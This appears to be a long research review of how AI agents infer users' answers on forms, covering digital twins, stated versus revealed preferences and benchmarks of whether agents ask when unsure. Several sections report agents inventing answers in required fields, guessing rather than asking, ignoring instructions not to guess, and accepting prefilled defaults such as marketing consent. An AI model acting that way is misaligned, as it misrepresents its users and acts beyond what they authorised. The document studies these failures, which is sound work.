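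### The pull toward the typical answer

Twins' answers vary too little from person to person. In the Columbia studies, they varied less than the humans' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues also measured how far the answers of full twins, which had 500 of each person's answers, were from other sets of answers, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance. The average distance was 0.132 from GPT-4.1's answers with demographics only, 0.175 from its answers with no personal data, and 0.252 from the people's own answers. On average, then, a full twin was still closer to a generic person of the same age, sex, income and politics than to the individual it was meant to match.

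Some of this is what sensible guessing looks like when the evidence is weak. Suppose people's answers to a question have a variance of σ², and a model has the average right. If it enters the average for everyone, its expected squared error is σ². If it makes its answers vary as much as real people's do, with a correlation of r, the error becomes

2(1 − r)σ²

When the correlation r between inferred answers and people's own is 0.2, lifelike answers, which vary as much as real ones, have a mean squared error of 1.6σ², where σ² is the variance of people's own answers. Entering the average every time has a smaller error, σ². Lifelike answers are more accurate than the average only when r is above 0.5. At 0.2, the best strategy is to move each answer slightly away from the average, which reduces the error by only 4% compared with entering the average.

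Making the twins vary more would therefore produce a more realistic group but, at this level of correlation, less accurate answers for individuals. Cautious guesses, however, are most wrong for people who are far from average. If most tenants rate quiet at 3, an agent that enters 3 for every tenant will score well overall but will be wrong about those who are moving because of noise from a bar downstairs.

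Language models also have biases that the personal data doesn't remove. In the Columbia studies, twins' answers rated targeted advertising as less intrusive than people's own answers did, and were more accepting of algorithms in hiring. Twins also more often gave answers that sound good. Some of their answers were too accurate. In the Twin-2K-500 tests, 98.8% of twins gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations, a question that researchers use because people have to guess. On a real form, similar errors could lead an agent to consent to marketing that its user would refuse, or to tell a bank that a novice understands bonds. Nobody tested those cases, but the direction of the errors is a reason to check such fields first.

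### Politics and unusual people

Political questions produced some of the twins' worst errors. About 45% of participants in the Twin-2K-500 study supported more deportations, but 74.1% of their twins opposed them. In the Columbia studies, correlations were lower for political outcomes than for other outcomes, even though every twin's data included the person's party and ideology.

The Dutch results do not necessarily contradict this, even though politics and values were among the subjects on which the models came closest to the panel. Jia and colleagues compared how the whole panel's answers divided, whereas Peng and colleagues checked whether the twins' answers distinguished one person from another. A model can match the overall division of answers without distinguishing between individuals. The studies also covered different countries and questions.

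Accuracy also varies from one political question to another. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, used GPT-5.4 to build a synthetic poll for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the answer. The 1,000 simulated Americans came from census records, and a statistical model filled in their political attitudes, so the study could test only group results. The poll was off by 2.1 points on approval of President Trump, which depends heavily on party and which pollsters ask about constantly, but by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about recent events in Venezuela. An agent that knows its user's party may do well on questions where party determines the answer and badly on the rest.

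In several of these studies, inferred answers were less accurate for people with uncommon views or habits. Jia and colleagues found the lowest agreement for respondents whose answers followed rare patterns, though agreement was similar across sexes, age groups and types of household. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate attendance at religious services. Average accuracy can hide these differences, and users can't easily tell whether the agent works badly for them.

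*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could predict people's answers from demographic details alone. On 16 questions about gender, politics and religion, answered by 100 people in the World Values Survey, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 all did only slightly better than chance. Yu and colleagues also had the models write opinions for people with various characteristics, and on half the questions the opinions all took the same side. For example, the models argued that governments should be allowed to film people in public places, whatever the person's background.

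### Mild views made stronger

An agent can also get the direction of an opinion right but its strength wrong. In the study by Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini chose the exact option on about 41% of the political questions, but correctly chose between agreeing and disagreeing on about 73%. In one example, a Protestant woman with little formal education agreed that being a housewife is as fulfilling as working for pay. The model stereotyped her and answered "strongly agree," explaining that such a woman would find deep fulfillment in managing her home. The percentages don't show how often the model exaggerated opinions like this, because answering "agree" for someone who strongly agreed would lower the score by the same amount.

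Exaggeration can also appear across a group even when no single answer looks extreme. An agent that picks the more likely answer for each person can turn a narrow majority into a unanimous one. This may have happened to some extent in the Twin-2K-500 study, which asked participants about a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but protected them from a 10% risk. About 45% of the people refused it, compared with 4% of their digital twins. The gap could also have come from the twins leaning toward medical authority.

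In an early Verasight test with GPT-4o-mini, the simulated respondents exaggerated both sides of a question about housing rules and almost never said "don't know". In the company's later poll, the simulated Democrats and Republicans were instead too moderate, and the results for each party drifted toward an even split. The method may explain part of the difference, because in the later poll GPT-5.4 gave a probability for each option instead of choosing one, which a form usually requires.

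The evidence that models strengthen mild views is weaker than the evidence that they pull answers toward the typical one. The two errors can occur together. If an agent enters "strongly agree" for everyone who agrees at all, its answers will be more extreme and more alike than people's own.

### Posts instead of questionnaires

In almost all of these studies, the model worked from answers people had given researchers in a survey or interview. Dana's agent has her email, purchases and three years of chats. Those records may contain her exact words about the bar downstairs, which no personality test would capture. But they are uneven and contain a lot about other people, and she didn't write them to describe herself.

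Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, came closer to that situation by using Facebook posts from 125 people, typically about 870 words per person. They also had each person's scores on five personality traits. Four older models read each person's posts and answered a 60-question personality test as that person. The researchers converted the answers into trait scores between 1 and 5 and compared them with the person's own scores. To see whether the posts helped, they also had the models take the test without them.

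| Model | Trait | Average error without posts | Average error with posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Openness | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | Agreeableness | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | Openness | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Agreeableness | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | Extraversion | 1.32 | 0.88 |

The first three rows come from tests in which the model answered one question at a time, and the last two from tests in which it answered all 60 together. The posts reduced the error in some cases but not consistently, and the models that improved most had started with very large errors. Llama's error of 0.68 with the posts was not much better than the 0.75 the researchers got by drawing agreeableness scores at random from the general population. Longer extracts from the posts didn't reliably reduce the error either.

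GPT-4 was also much less accurate about some people's openness than its average error suggests. The overall error was 0.50, well below the 0.68 from random draws, but it was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of the group had high scores, so a model that tended to describe people as open would be right about most of them.

These results come from old models and short records, and a personality score isn't the same as an entry on a form. A current assistant with years of a person's messages might do far better, particularly on subjects the person has written about, but none of the studies described here measured that. Their figures are not a direct estimate of an assistant's error rate, nor are they evidence that its ordinary memory would do better than a questionnaire.

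### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would need people who have used an assistant for about a year and have connected their email or files to it. Each would complete a set of realistic forms unaided, such as a rental application, an insurance questionnaire, a dating profile and an opinion survey. They would have to do this somewhere the assistant couldn't access, or it might find the answers in its memory. Two weeks later they would fill in the same forms again, to measure how consistently people answer each question themselves.

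The assistant would then complete the forms several times, without submitting them, using different amounts of information: none about the person, demographic details only, its ordinary memory and chat history, and everything the person had connected. The most useful comparison would be between demographic details and the fuller records, because it would show how much the assistant's accuracy depends on knowing about Dana herself rather than about 35-year-old women who rent. The researchers should also include an agent that always enters the most common answer.

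Four hundred participants would probably be enough for the experiment to detect a gain as small as the two points in the Dutch study. If the benefit of the extra records varied from person to person with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the standard error of the average would be 10/√400, or half a point.

Researchers would have to report results separately for recorded facts, facts the agent works out, preferences and free text, and have human judges compare the free text. They should also report how many people had at least one seriously wrong form, since a low average error could come from many small mistakes or a few serious ones. Participants could rate how much a wrong entry in each field would harm them before they see the agent's answers, and researchers could time how long each field takes to fill in. The rule for when an agent should answer without asking uses that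 harm, that time and the agent's error rate.

Accuracy would be a strong argument for letting the assistant answer if it predicted people's preferences, even unusual people's, almost as well as their own earlier answers do on a retest. Dana's agent should have asked her about quiet if the fuller records improved accuracy by only a point or two over demographic details alone.

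## Whether the person's own statement is the right standard

Accuracy scores for digital twins count the person's own answer as correct. That is fair if the person has a settled view and the form asks for it. But suppose Dana is unsure how much quiet matters to her, and would enter 4 two-thirds of the time and 3 the rest. An agent that always entered 4 would be marked wrong a third of the time, even though it hadn't misjudged her. She might also be mistaken about herself, as someone might be who says they don't care about money but spends an hour comparing prices before buying a kettle.

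Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose more than what they say. If they are right, an agent with years of Dana's records might infer her preferences more accurately than she can describe them, and some mismatches would be errors in her answer rather than the agent's. The evidence on this comes from experiments with lotteries, ratings and simulated shoppers, not from assistants filling in real forms.

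### Thirteen lotteries and a written instruction

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, directly compared people's choices with their written instructions, using real money. Between February and April 2026, 267 Americans each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose for them, while they could still see their earlier choices. After that, they made their own choices in 13 new but similar pairs. The 267 exclude 23 people who had pasted text into their instructions and six whose instructions were useless, such as "select A".

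Two agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, predicted the new choices, one from the person's first 13 choices and the other from the written instruction. Participants' bonuses could depend on either agent's decisions, so a careless instruction might cost them money. When participants made the new choices, they didn't know the researchers would use those choices to score the agents, so they had no reason to stick to what they had written.

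| What the agent had | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's choices on two easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Claude was 74% accurate when given a person's 13 choices and 71% accurate when given the instruction. The difference is too consistent to be chance, but it amounts to about 0.4 of a question in 13. With no personal information, Claude was already about 65% accurate. Two choices were enough to match the instruction if they came from the harder questions, because nearly everyone answers the easy ones alike. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75%, so Claude used them about as well as the model did.

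The instructions fell short mainly because people found them hard to write. People's instructions averaged 239 characters and often used words like "highest" and "chance", while Claude's averaged 1,546 characters and referred far more often to expected value. Claude's instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, so written instructions can convey the information in those choices. An agent could therefore draft a description of its user's preferences and have the user correct it. Dana, for example, could cross out "tolerates noise when the rent is low".

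The averages hide large differences between people. The choices worked better for 46% of participants and the instruction for 28%, while the two tied for the rest. Part of the explanation lies in a well-known inconsistency in how people treat risk. Some people prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but switch to the larger prize when both chances shrink to a quarter of their size, 25% against 20%. In the standard theory, where u is the value of a prize and winning nothing is worth 0, the switch makes no sense:

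u(small) > 0.8 × u(large) implies 0.25 × u(small) > 0.2 × u(large)

Each person in the experiment had four chances to show this kind of inconsistency. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none. Each inconsistency lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent given the instruction and by 2.6 points for the agent given the choices. People with complicated preferences may find them especially hard to put into words.

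Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. A setting that lets users choose between "learn from what I do" and "follow what I write" would therefore do little to protect them.

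When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the main results barely changed. But GPT-5.4 wrote less useful instructions than Claude, and agents using them reached only 71%. When an agent had both kinds of evidence and the two conflicted, Claude followed the written instruction 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. If Dana's note and her lease conflict, her entry may depend on which company's assistant she uses.

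### The later choice as the test of truth

In this experiment, a "stated" preference is the person's written instruction, and the experiment checks predictions against what the person chose later. That later choice corresponds to Dana's own answer on a form. The results show that earlier answers predict a new answer slightly better than a description does. They don't show that behavior is a better standard than the person's own answer, because that answer was the standard throughout. Someone who wants the agent to ask Dana about quiet can accept all the figures and should be only a little warier of relying on her note.

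The test also favored the agent that had seen the person's choices, because it had to predict another decision of the same kind, between two options with the odds listed. Dana's lease, by contrast, is a single decision, and the alternatives are unknown. Even for risk, *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* concludes that the method of measurement may have a major effect on the preferences researchers find, so lottery choices might predict answers to an investment questionnaire less well than they predict other lottery choices. Ellis and Huang write that where people act impulsively, or say what sounds respectable, their "true preferences may be unclear".

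### People who misdescribe themselves

People can also be wrong about what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people saw pairs of imaginary emails and chose which one they would rather have AI help with. Afterwards, they ranked urgency as the most important of four factors. But urgency had no relationship with their choices, which mostly followed how much effort the email would take to write.

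The mistake was smaller than it sounds, because participants ranked both urgency and effort highly (2.06 and 2.18 on average, where 1 is the top rank). A rule based on their rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted all four factors equally and 61.3% for one based on the choices people made. Always guessing the more common response would have been right 55.2% of the time. The rule based on people's choices was more accurate than the one based on their rankings, but none of the rules predicted the choices very accurately.

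Some apparent mistakes come from the researcher's measurements. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from 1,396 people who said which qualities they valued in a chatbot's answers and then rated 29,347 answers. The researchers first measured each quality from the text, for instance by counting the numbers and names in an answer as a sign that it was informative. On these measures, people's priorities had almost no connection with their ratings. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of each chatbot, they found that people who cared more about a quality did give higher ratings to chatbots that others thought had it.

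An agent's inference can have the same flaw as those word counts. The agent treated living above a bar as a measure of Dana's tolerance for noise. Her own answer of 4 contradicts this, but the contradiction may only show that where she lives is a bad measure.

Participants' concrete requests predicted their ratings better than their general priorities did. Participants tended to rate longer answers higher, but less so if they had asked for shorter answers in other conversations. How they ranked general qualities didn't predict how strongly they favored longer answers. By the same reasoning, "no bedrooms facing a main road" would probably help Dana's agent more than "quiet matters to me".

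### Preferences formed while answering

So far the assumption has been that Dana has a preference and the difficulty is finding it. Many psychologists think that people often form a preference only when somebody asks. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a review from 1995, reports a classic test on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where players considered two bets:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
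|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Riskier | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

Players split about evenly when they chose between the two bets. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, about 88% put a higher price on the riskier bet, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer one. Naming a price seems to draw attention to the 79 chips the riskier bet could win, because a price is also an amount of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds. Economists who set out to discredit the finding reproduced it. A much more recent paper, *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, describes the pattern as robust.

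The effect also appears outside gambling. Slovic describes a choice between two road safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Two-thirds of people chose the program that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programs equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives.

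Forms ask about preferences both as choices and as prices. One landlord might ask Dana to choose between a quiet flat and a cheap one, and another might ask how much extra rent she would pay for quiet. Her answers could conflict, and an agent that correctly predicted the first might be wrong about the second. She may have no settled preference that would make one answer the true one.

This view has limits. In experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, the reversals eventually disappeared. Slovic applies the idea mainly to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. People presumably know whether they like something familiar, such as coffee. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* describes a rival view, that people have stable preferences and each method of asking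 reveals them more or less clearly.

Preferences formed during a decision may not last. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were deciding, then returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in a second. An agent that saves Dana's 4 for her next application could be saving a view she held only while filling in the first.

People's opinions can also be unsettled. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a park rated their agreement with moral statements on a clipboard. The researchers then used a hidden paper slip to reverse the meaning of two statements and asked participants to explain their ratings. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said. Some may simply have trusted a form in their own handwriting.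 But even where people had chosen the most extreme rating, they missed nearly a third of the reversals, so a strong answer doesn't guarantee a settled opinion.

### Shoppers who don't yet know what they want

If people form preferences as they go along, an agent can't always get an answer by asking. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) divides the features of a product into three kinds. A shopper can state a preference about price immediately, but may need to see examples before choosing a neckline and may need an explanation before choosing between two technical fabrics. In the study, 25 people imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten features. Every one of them asked for examples or an explanation at least once. Examples led to a stated preference in 85% of cases and explanations in 75%.

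Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark called CoShop on this idea. It has 300 simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item that a real customer bought or rated highly. At first, the shopper is aware of only a few of their own preferences. The agent can talk to the shopper for up to five turns, showing examples or explaining features to make them aware of more. It then recommends five items, and succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

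Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences from the start, but the shoppers picked the right item only 27.6% of the time after a conversation. GPT-5.2 had the best result of any agent, 56% on clothes. The five agents asked many questions and showed examples, but didn't offer technical explanations unprompted. Newer models may do better.

Past behavior did not replace the conversation. Giving two of the agents the shoppers' rating histories didn't improve accuracy, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 42% to 34% on clothes. Replacing the agents' descriptions of items with complete ones helped more, raising GPT-4.1-mini's average accuracy across the three kinds of product from 36% to 46%.

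CoShop is a weaker test of constructed preference than its description suggests, because the target item fixes each simulated shopper's preferences from the start and the conversation only uncovers them. Real people could be harder to help, and there might be no correct item for them. The sweater study is also limited, because the researchers counted any preference a person stated after an explanation without checking whether the person still held it later.

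Leaving a form field blank for the person to fill in may not be enough. If an application asks for the lowest energy rating Dana would accept, and she has never heard of energy ratings, her own answer will be close to random. The agent could first tell her how each rating would affect her heating bill. This would influence her answer, but so would asking the question without an explanation. Slovic quotes earlier work describing people who design such questions as architects who help build a value, "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there".

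### The model's own inconsistency

A model's inferences about a person can depend on how somebody asks, just as the person's own answers can, so they aren't necessarily a steadier standard. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), from Cornell and Georgia Tech, found this weakness in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models short descriptions of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels, and had the models estimate, in two ways that ought to agree, what the person would pay.

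Suppose a model estimates that Dana would pay up to 1,120 for flat A, which costs 1,000, and up to 1,170 for flat B, which costs 1,100. Flat A is then worth 120 more to her than its price, and flat B is worth 70 more. The difference is

(1,170 − 1,100) − (1,120 − 1,000) = −50

so flat B would have to be 50 cheaper for her to like them equally. Now suppose the model has to estimate that price change directly, and answers that flat B could cost 30 more. The first method picks A for her and the second picks B, from the same description.

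Ford and colleagues asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 300 such questions each and repeated every question 15 times to average out random variation. No single set of values could reproduce the averages for any of the models. The best-fitting values were typically off by 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Depending on the model, the two methods gave measurably different amounts in 42% to 88% of comparisons, but clearly favored opposite offers in only 2% to 12.5%.

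The study included no human answers, so it can't show whether the models are less consistent than people, or which of a model's two estimates is closer to what the person wants. But it weakens the argument that inferred answers are better when people are unsure of their own. Dana's uncertainty about quiet doesn't make the agent's 2 more authoritative, since the agent might have answered 3 if it had phrased the question differently.

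### When habit and considered wish conflict

Whether behavior should outrank a person's answer depends on what the form asks for. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Brown (2026) draws on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something (a first-order desire) and wanting to want it (a second-order desire). Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter, though her habits at work are a lawyer's. Brown argues that recommendation systems frustrate second-order desires when they rely on behavior alone.

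Suppose Dana orders about 12 takeaways a month and wants to cut down to four. A delivery app updates its profile form, and her agent has her order history.

| Question on the form | What her history suggests | What she would enter | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many orders do you expect to place next month? | 12 | 4 | Probably 12 |
| Set a monthly limit on your orders | 12 or more | 4 | 4 |
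| May we send you offers in the evening? | Yes, she often uses them | No | No |
| Describe your eating habits | "I order in most weeks" | "I mostly cook, and I'm trying to cook more" | Part of each |

The first question calls for a prediction, and a year of orders is probably better evidence than a resolution. The answer could affect which plan is cheaper for her. If delivery costs 2 an order and a subscription with free delivery costs 10 a month, subscribing would save her 14 a month if she orders 12 times, but cost her an extra 2 if she orders four times. However, free delivery might also keep her ordering, and she could reasonably turn it down for that reason, so the agent can't choose a plan from an accurate forecast alone.

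The agent's forecast of how many orders Dana will place is irrelevant to the limit. She wants a limit of four because she expects to be tempted by a fifth order, so an agent that sets it at 12 because she usually places 12 defeats its purpose. The question about offers is a request for consent. She may well tap on an offer when she is hungry at nine in the evening, but that doesn't mean she agreed in advance to receive it. She would still have authority over both fields even if the agent could predict her behavior perfectly, just as she would over a declaration.

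The last question shows that the distinction doesn't always follow the type of field. Dana is the authority on whether she is trying to cook more, but "I mostly cook" is a claim about the past month that her orders and her kitchen could show to be false. Her answer to an insurer about the cigarettes she smokes at parties would also be a factual claim. A survey about rent control, however, is meant to record what she thinks, even if she votes differently.

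Someone who favors behavior as the standard could reply that people's stated wishes are sometimes just for show. Dana might say she wants to cook more because it sounds healthy, yet be content with her noodles. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. By that definition, neither a number she types in a hurry nor a habit is automatically a considered preference. The agent can't tell from the orders alone whether she regrets them. But it can show her that she has averaged 12 a month since June and then ask what limit she wants, so that she decides for herself with better information.

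Research on social media gives some support to asking people directly. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults found alternatives based on their stated preferences more satisfying than feeds based on their behavior. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) cites a study on Twitter, now X, with a similar result for political posts. But a feed presents a new temptation every few seconds, so people's habits may conflict much less with their wishes when they fill in a rental application.

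### What would change each side's mind

For preferences such as quiet, the strongest evidence would come from asking people again after they have lived with their choice. Before a move, researchers could have tenants rate how much quiet matters to them and have an agent infer the same ratings from the tenants' histories. Six months later, they could ask the tenants how much the noise bothers them and whether they would choose the flat again. If the inferred ratings predicted these answers better, people who want the agent to ask would have to concede that a person's own answer is sometimes the poorer guide to what they want. The claim that we can learn more from people's choices than from their answers would be much weaker if the tenants' own ratings predicted better, especially among those who had moved because of noise.

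A second test would be to ask the same people about quiet in different formats, some weeks apart. If Dana's 4 became the equivalent of a 2 whenever the form asked about extra rent, a two-point gap between her answer and the agent's would be weak evidence of a mistake by the agent. If she gave equivalent answers each time, the gap would be the agent's error.

Neither test could settle who should consent to evening offers. Evidence about delegation is more relevant to that question. Researchers could show people every consent an agent had given for them over a year and ask whether they wanted the arrangement to continue. If nearly everyone did, and clearly understood what it covered, requiring them to tick each box would be harder to defend, because the agent would be relying on permission its user had stated rather than permission it had inferred.

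## Whether agents notice when they do not know the answer

Dana's agent could have avoided its mistake about quiet by recognizing how weak its evidence was and asking her. Researchers have begun to test whether agents do this, and so far the agents have done poorly. The tests use invented records, and where the agent can ask questions, a language model plays the user, so they don't measure how often agents go wrong on real people's forms.

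### Why forms invite guessing

If a friend asked the agent in a chat whether Dana needs a quiet flat, the agent could reply that it isn't sure. It can't say so in a required field that only accepts a number from 1 to 5.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured how much the format matters by giving 13 language models questions that had no answer. In the main test, a model saw a social media post and its number of likes and replies, but not the replies. It then had to describe how people were reacting, so any definite answer was invented. The model answered in one of three formats. The first was a few sentences of prose, and the second was a set of fields that each also accepted "insufficient evidence" or a blank. The third had required fields that accepted neither, including a mood from a fixed list, several themes and a typical quotation. The table shows how often the models gave a definite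 answer, as a percentage of trials.

| Model | Prose | Fields with a way out | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Nine models that anyone can download | 65 to 100 | 60 to 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 could evidently recognize that the evidence was missing, since it invented a reaction in only one of 40 trials when it answered in prose and in none when it could choose "insufficient evidence". When it had to fill in required fields, it invented a reaction in all 40 trials.

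In every trial, Haiku, the smallest Claude model, refused to fill in the required fields and explained why in prose. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials, while Sonnet usually invented an answer whatever the format. Because these differences don't follow the models' size, Usman attributes them to training. That is plausible, though the experiment compared finished models and didn't vary their training. Refusing also has a drawback, since a program that requires a completed form will treat a paragraph of explanation as an error.

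The downloadable models rarely used the "insufficient evidence" option. Usman also ran five of them with software that restricted their output to valid entries, including that one. In about 200 trials, none of the five used it for the mood, the themes or the quotation. Two used it a total of 12 times for a less important field, how controversial the post was, after making up all the other entries.

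A second test used support tickets for 20 phone calls that nobody had transcribed. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 always picked a mood for the customer from the fixed list, such as "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket from someone who had called three times before. But when the format required a quotation, it wrote all 20 times that none was available. An agent can express doubt in a text box but not in a menu or on a five-point scale. Dana's agent may therefore be most likely to enter a guess without saying so in the fields that look the most precise.

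None of the three Claude models invented anything about the customers, not even Sonnet, which had readily invented the mood of a crowd. How a model behaves on one kind of form is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on another. When the tickets did include a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't refusing everything.

Telling a model not to guess didn't reliably stop it from guessing. Usman instructed six models not to infer the mood, but the instruction made no difference to four of them, including GPT-5.5, when fields were required. Each model had only ten trials, but the result suggests that Dana couldn't rely on adding "don't guess my preferences" to her note.

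The samples in the main test are small too. With 40 trials, GPT-5.5's true rate of inventing answers in prose could be as high as 13%. The companies have since replaced the GPT and Claude models in the table, and nobody has published the same test on their successors. The models in the test also had no evidence and nobody to ask, whereas Dana's agent has three years of records and can text her.

### Evidence that doesn't settle the question

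Agents may find it harder to notice that they don't know an answer when they have some evidence. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models ranking puzzles, some of which had no answer. Suppose Dana ranks quiet first, a garden second, parking third and a balcony fourth. One flat has only quiet, and another has only the other three. Her ranking doesn't show which flat she would prefer, because it leaves out how much more she values quiet than the other features.

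On almost every puzzle of this kind, all four models chose the option containing the top-ranked item, even when that was the option's only item and the other option had twenty. They seldom mentioned that they had assumed anything. When the models could write programs, they built the same assumption into the code and still got these puzzles wrong every time.

The models were best at noticing that a question was unanswerable when the item it concerned was missing from the list. They were worst on comparisons, where the list looked complete and they had to work out that no answer followed from it. Dana's agent faces both situations. It would probably notice that it had no payslips. But her lease provides some evidence about noise, so the agent can infer a 2 without noticing that the lease supports a 4 almost as well.

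Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks, but on one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to choose it even when the answer followed from the information. The tasks are abstract puzzles and the models are about a year old, but the models' unstated assumption closely resembles what Dana's agent did with her lease.

### What to infer and what to ask

The closest test to Dana's situation is *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Ohio State University and Apple. The researchers built a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and 3,051 past events in the life of an invented user, Jordan Avery. They gave agents 130 requests that left something out, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". Jordan's history shows which restaurant is the usual one, but not the time or the number of guests, which only Jordan knows. Human reviewers checked that each missing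 detail was clearly either something the history shows or something only Jordan knows.

The agents received the full history and could question Jordan, who was played by a language model that answered only what they asked. They were instructed to ask when they couldn't confidently determine an important detail. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Agent | Requests completed correctly | Right on details in the history | Right on details only Jordan knew | Share of those details it asked about | Share of its questions that were needed |
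|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5 | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |

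Even the best agent asked about fewer than half of the details it could learn only by asking. The agents operated the phone well, carrying out 78% to 92% of the required actions, so most failures came from getting the user's wishes wrong.

Ning and colleagues examined the failures of two agents and found two ways in which they failed to ask the user for missing details. In the first, the agent recognized that something was missing and guessed. For example, it assumed that a ride "with friends" meant a group of no more than four and booked a car with one seat too few. In its written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered whether to ask, then argued for guessing. In the second, the agent never treated the detail as a choice. When asked to book a round trip over "a few days coming up", it accepted the dates that the app had already filled in. Real forms contain many such defaults, like a preselected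 contract length or a ticked box for marketing emails, and an agent that overlooks them gives an answer without even guessing what the person wants.

With more data about the user, the agents got better at inferring answers but no better at asking for details they needed. As Qwen3.8-27B received more of Jordan's history, it asked fewer questions, and the share of necessary details it asked about fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. If the same holds for real assistants, giving Dana's agent access to her email and purchases could make it less likely to ask her about quiet, even though neither source contains anything about it.

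Agents asked more readily when something visibly blocked them. They asked Jordan 2.3 times as many questions when Jordan's usual choice had become unavailable. An agent can see that an item is sold out, but nothing on the screen shows that the agent doesn't know what Jordan prefers.

Ning and colleagues also tried making two agents look for missing information and ask about it before starting. Sonnet 5 then asked about 85.0% of the details that only Jordan knew, up from 25.7%, and completed 53.8% of the requests. But the share of its questions that were needed fell to 42.5%. The published percentages imply that there were 113 such details. With the extra step, the number Sonnet 5 asked about rose from 29 to 96, and the number of unnecessary questions it asked rose from 19 to 130.

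*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark for Android phones, also found that agents asked too little. It attributed two-thirds of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on personalized tasks to insufficient clarification and only 2% to misidentifying a preference. However, the benchmark doesn't separate details an agent could have found in the user's records from those it had to ask for, so some of these failures may have been failures to read the records. Asking more often didn't guarantee success either. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions as Sonnet 4.6 but completed fewer tasks.

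### Questions that miss the gap

When agents do ask, they often ask about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rephrase each of 74 web tasks as various invented people might, such as a retired person on a low income or a manager with a deadline. The rephrased requests often left out details given in the originals, and average task completion across nine agents fell from 69% to 44%.

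Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the 53% were probably harmless confirmations, since agents asked most often when the user wanted to review the work first.

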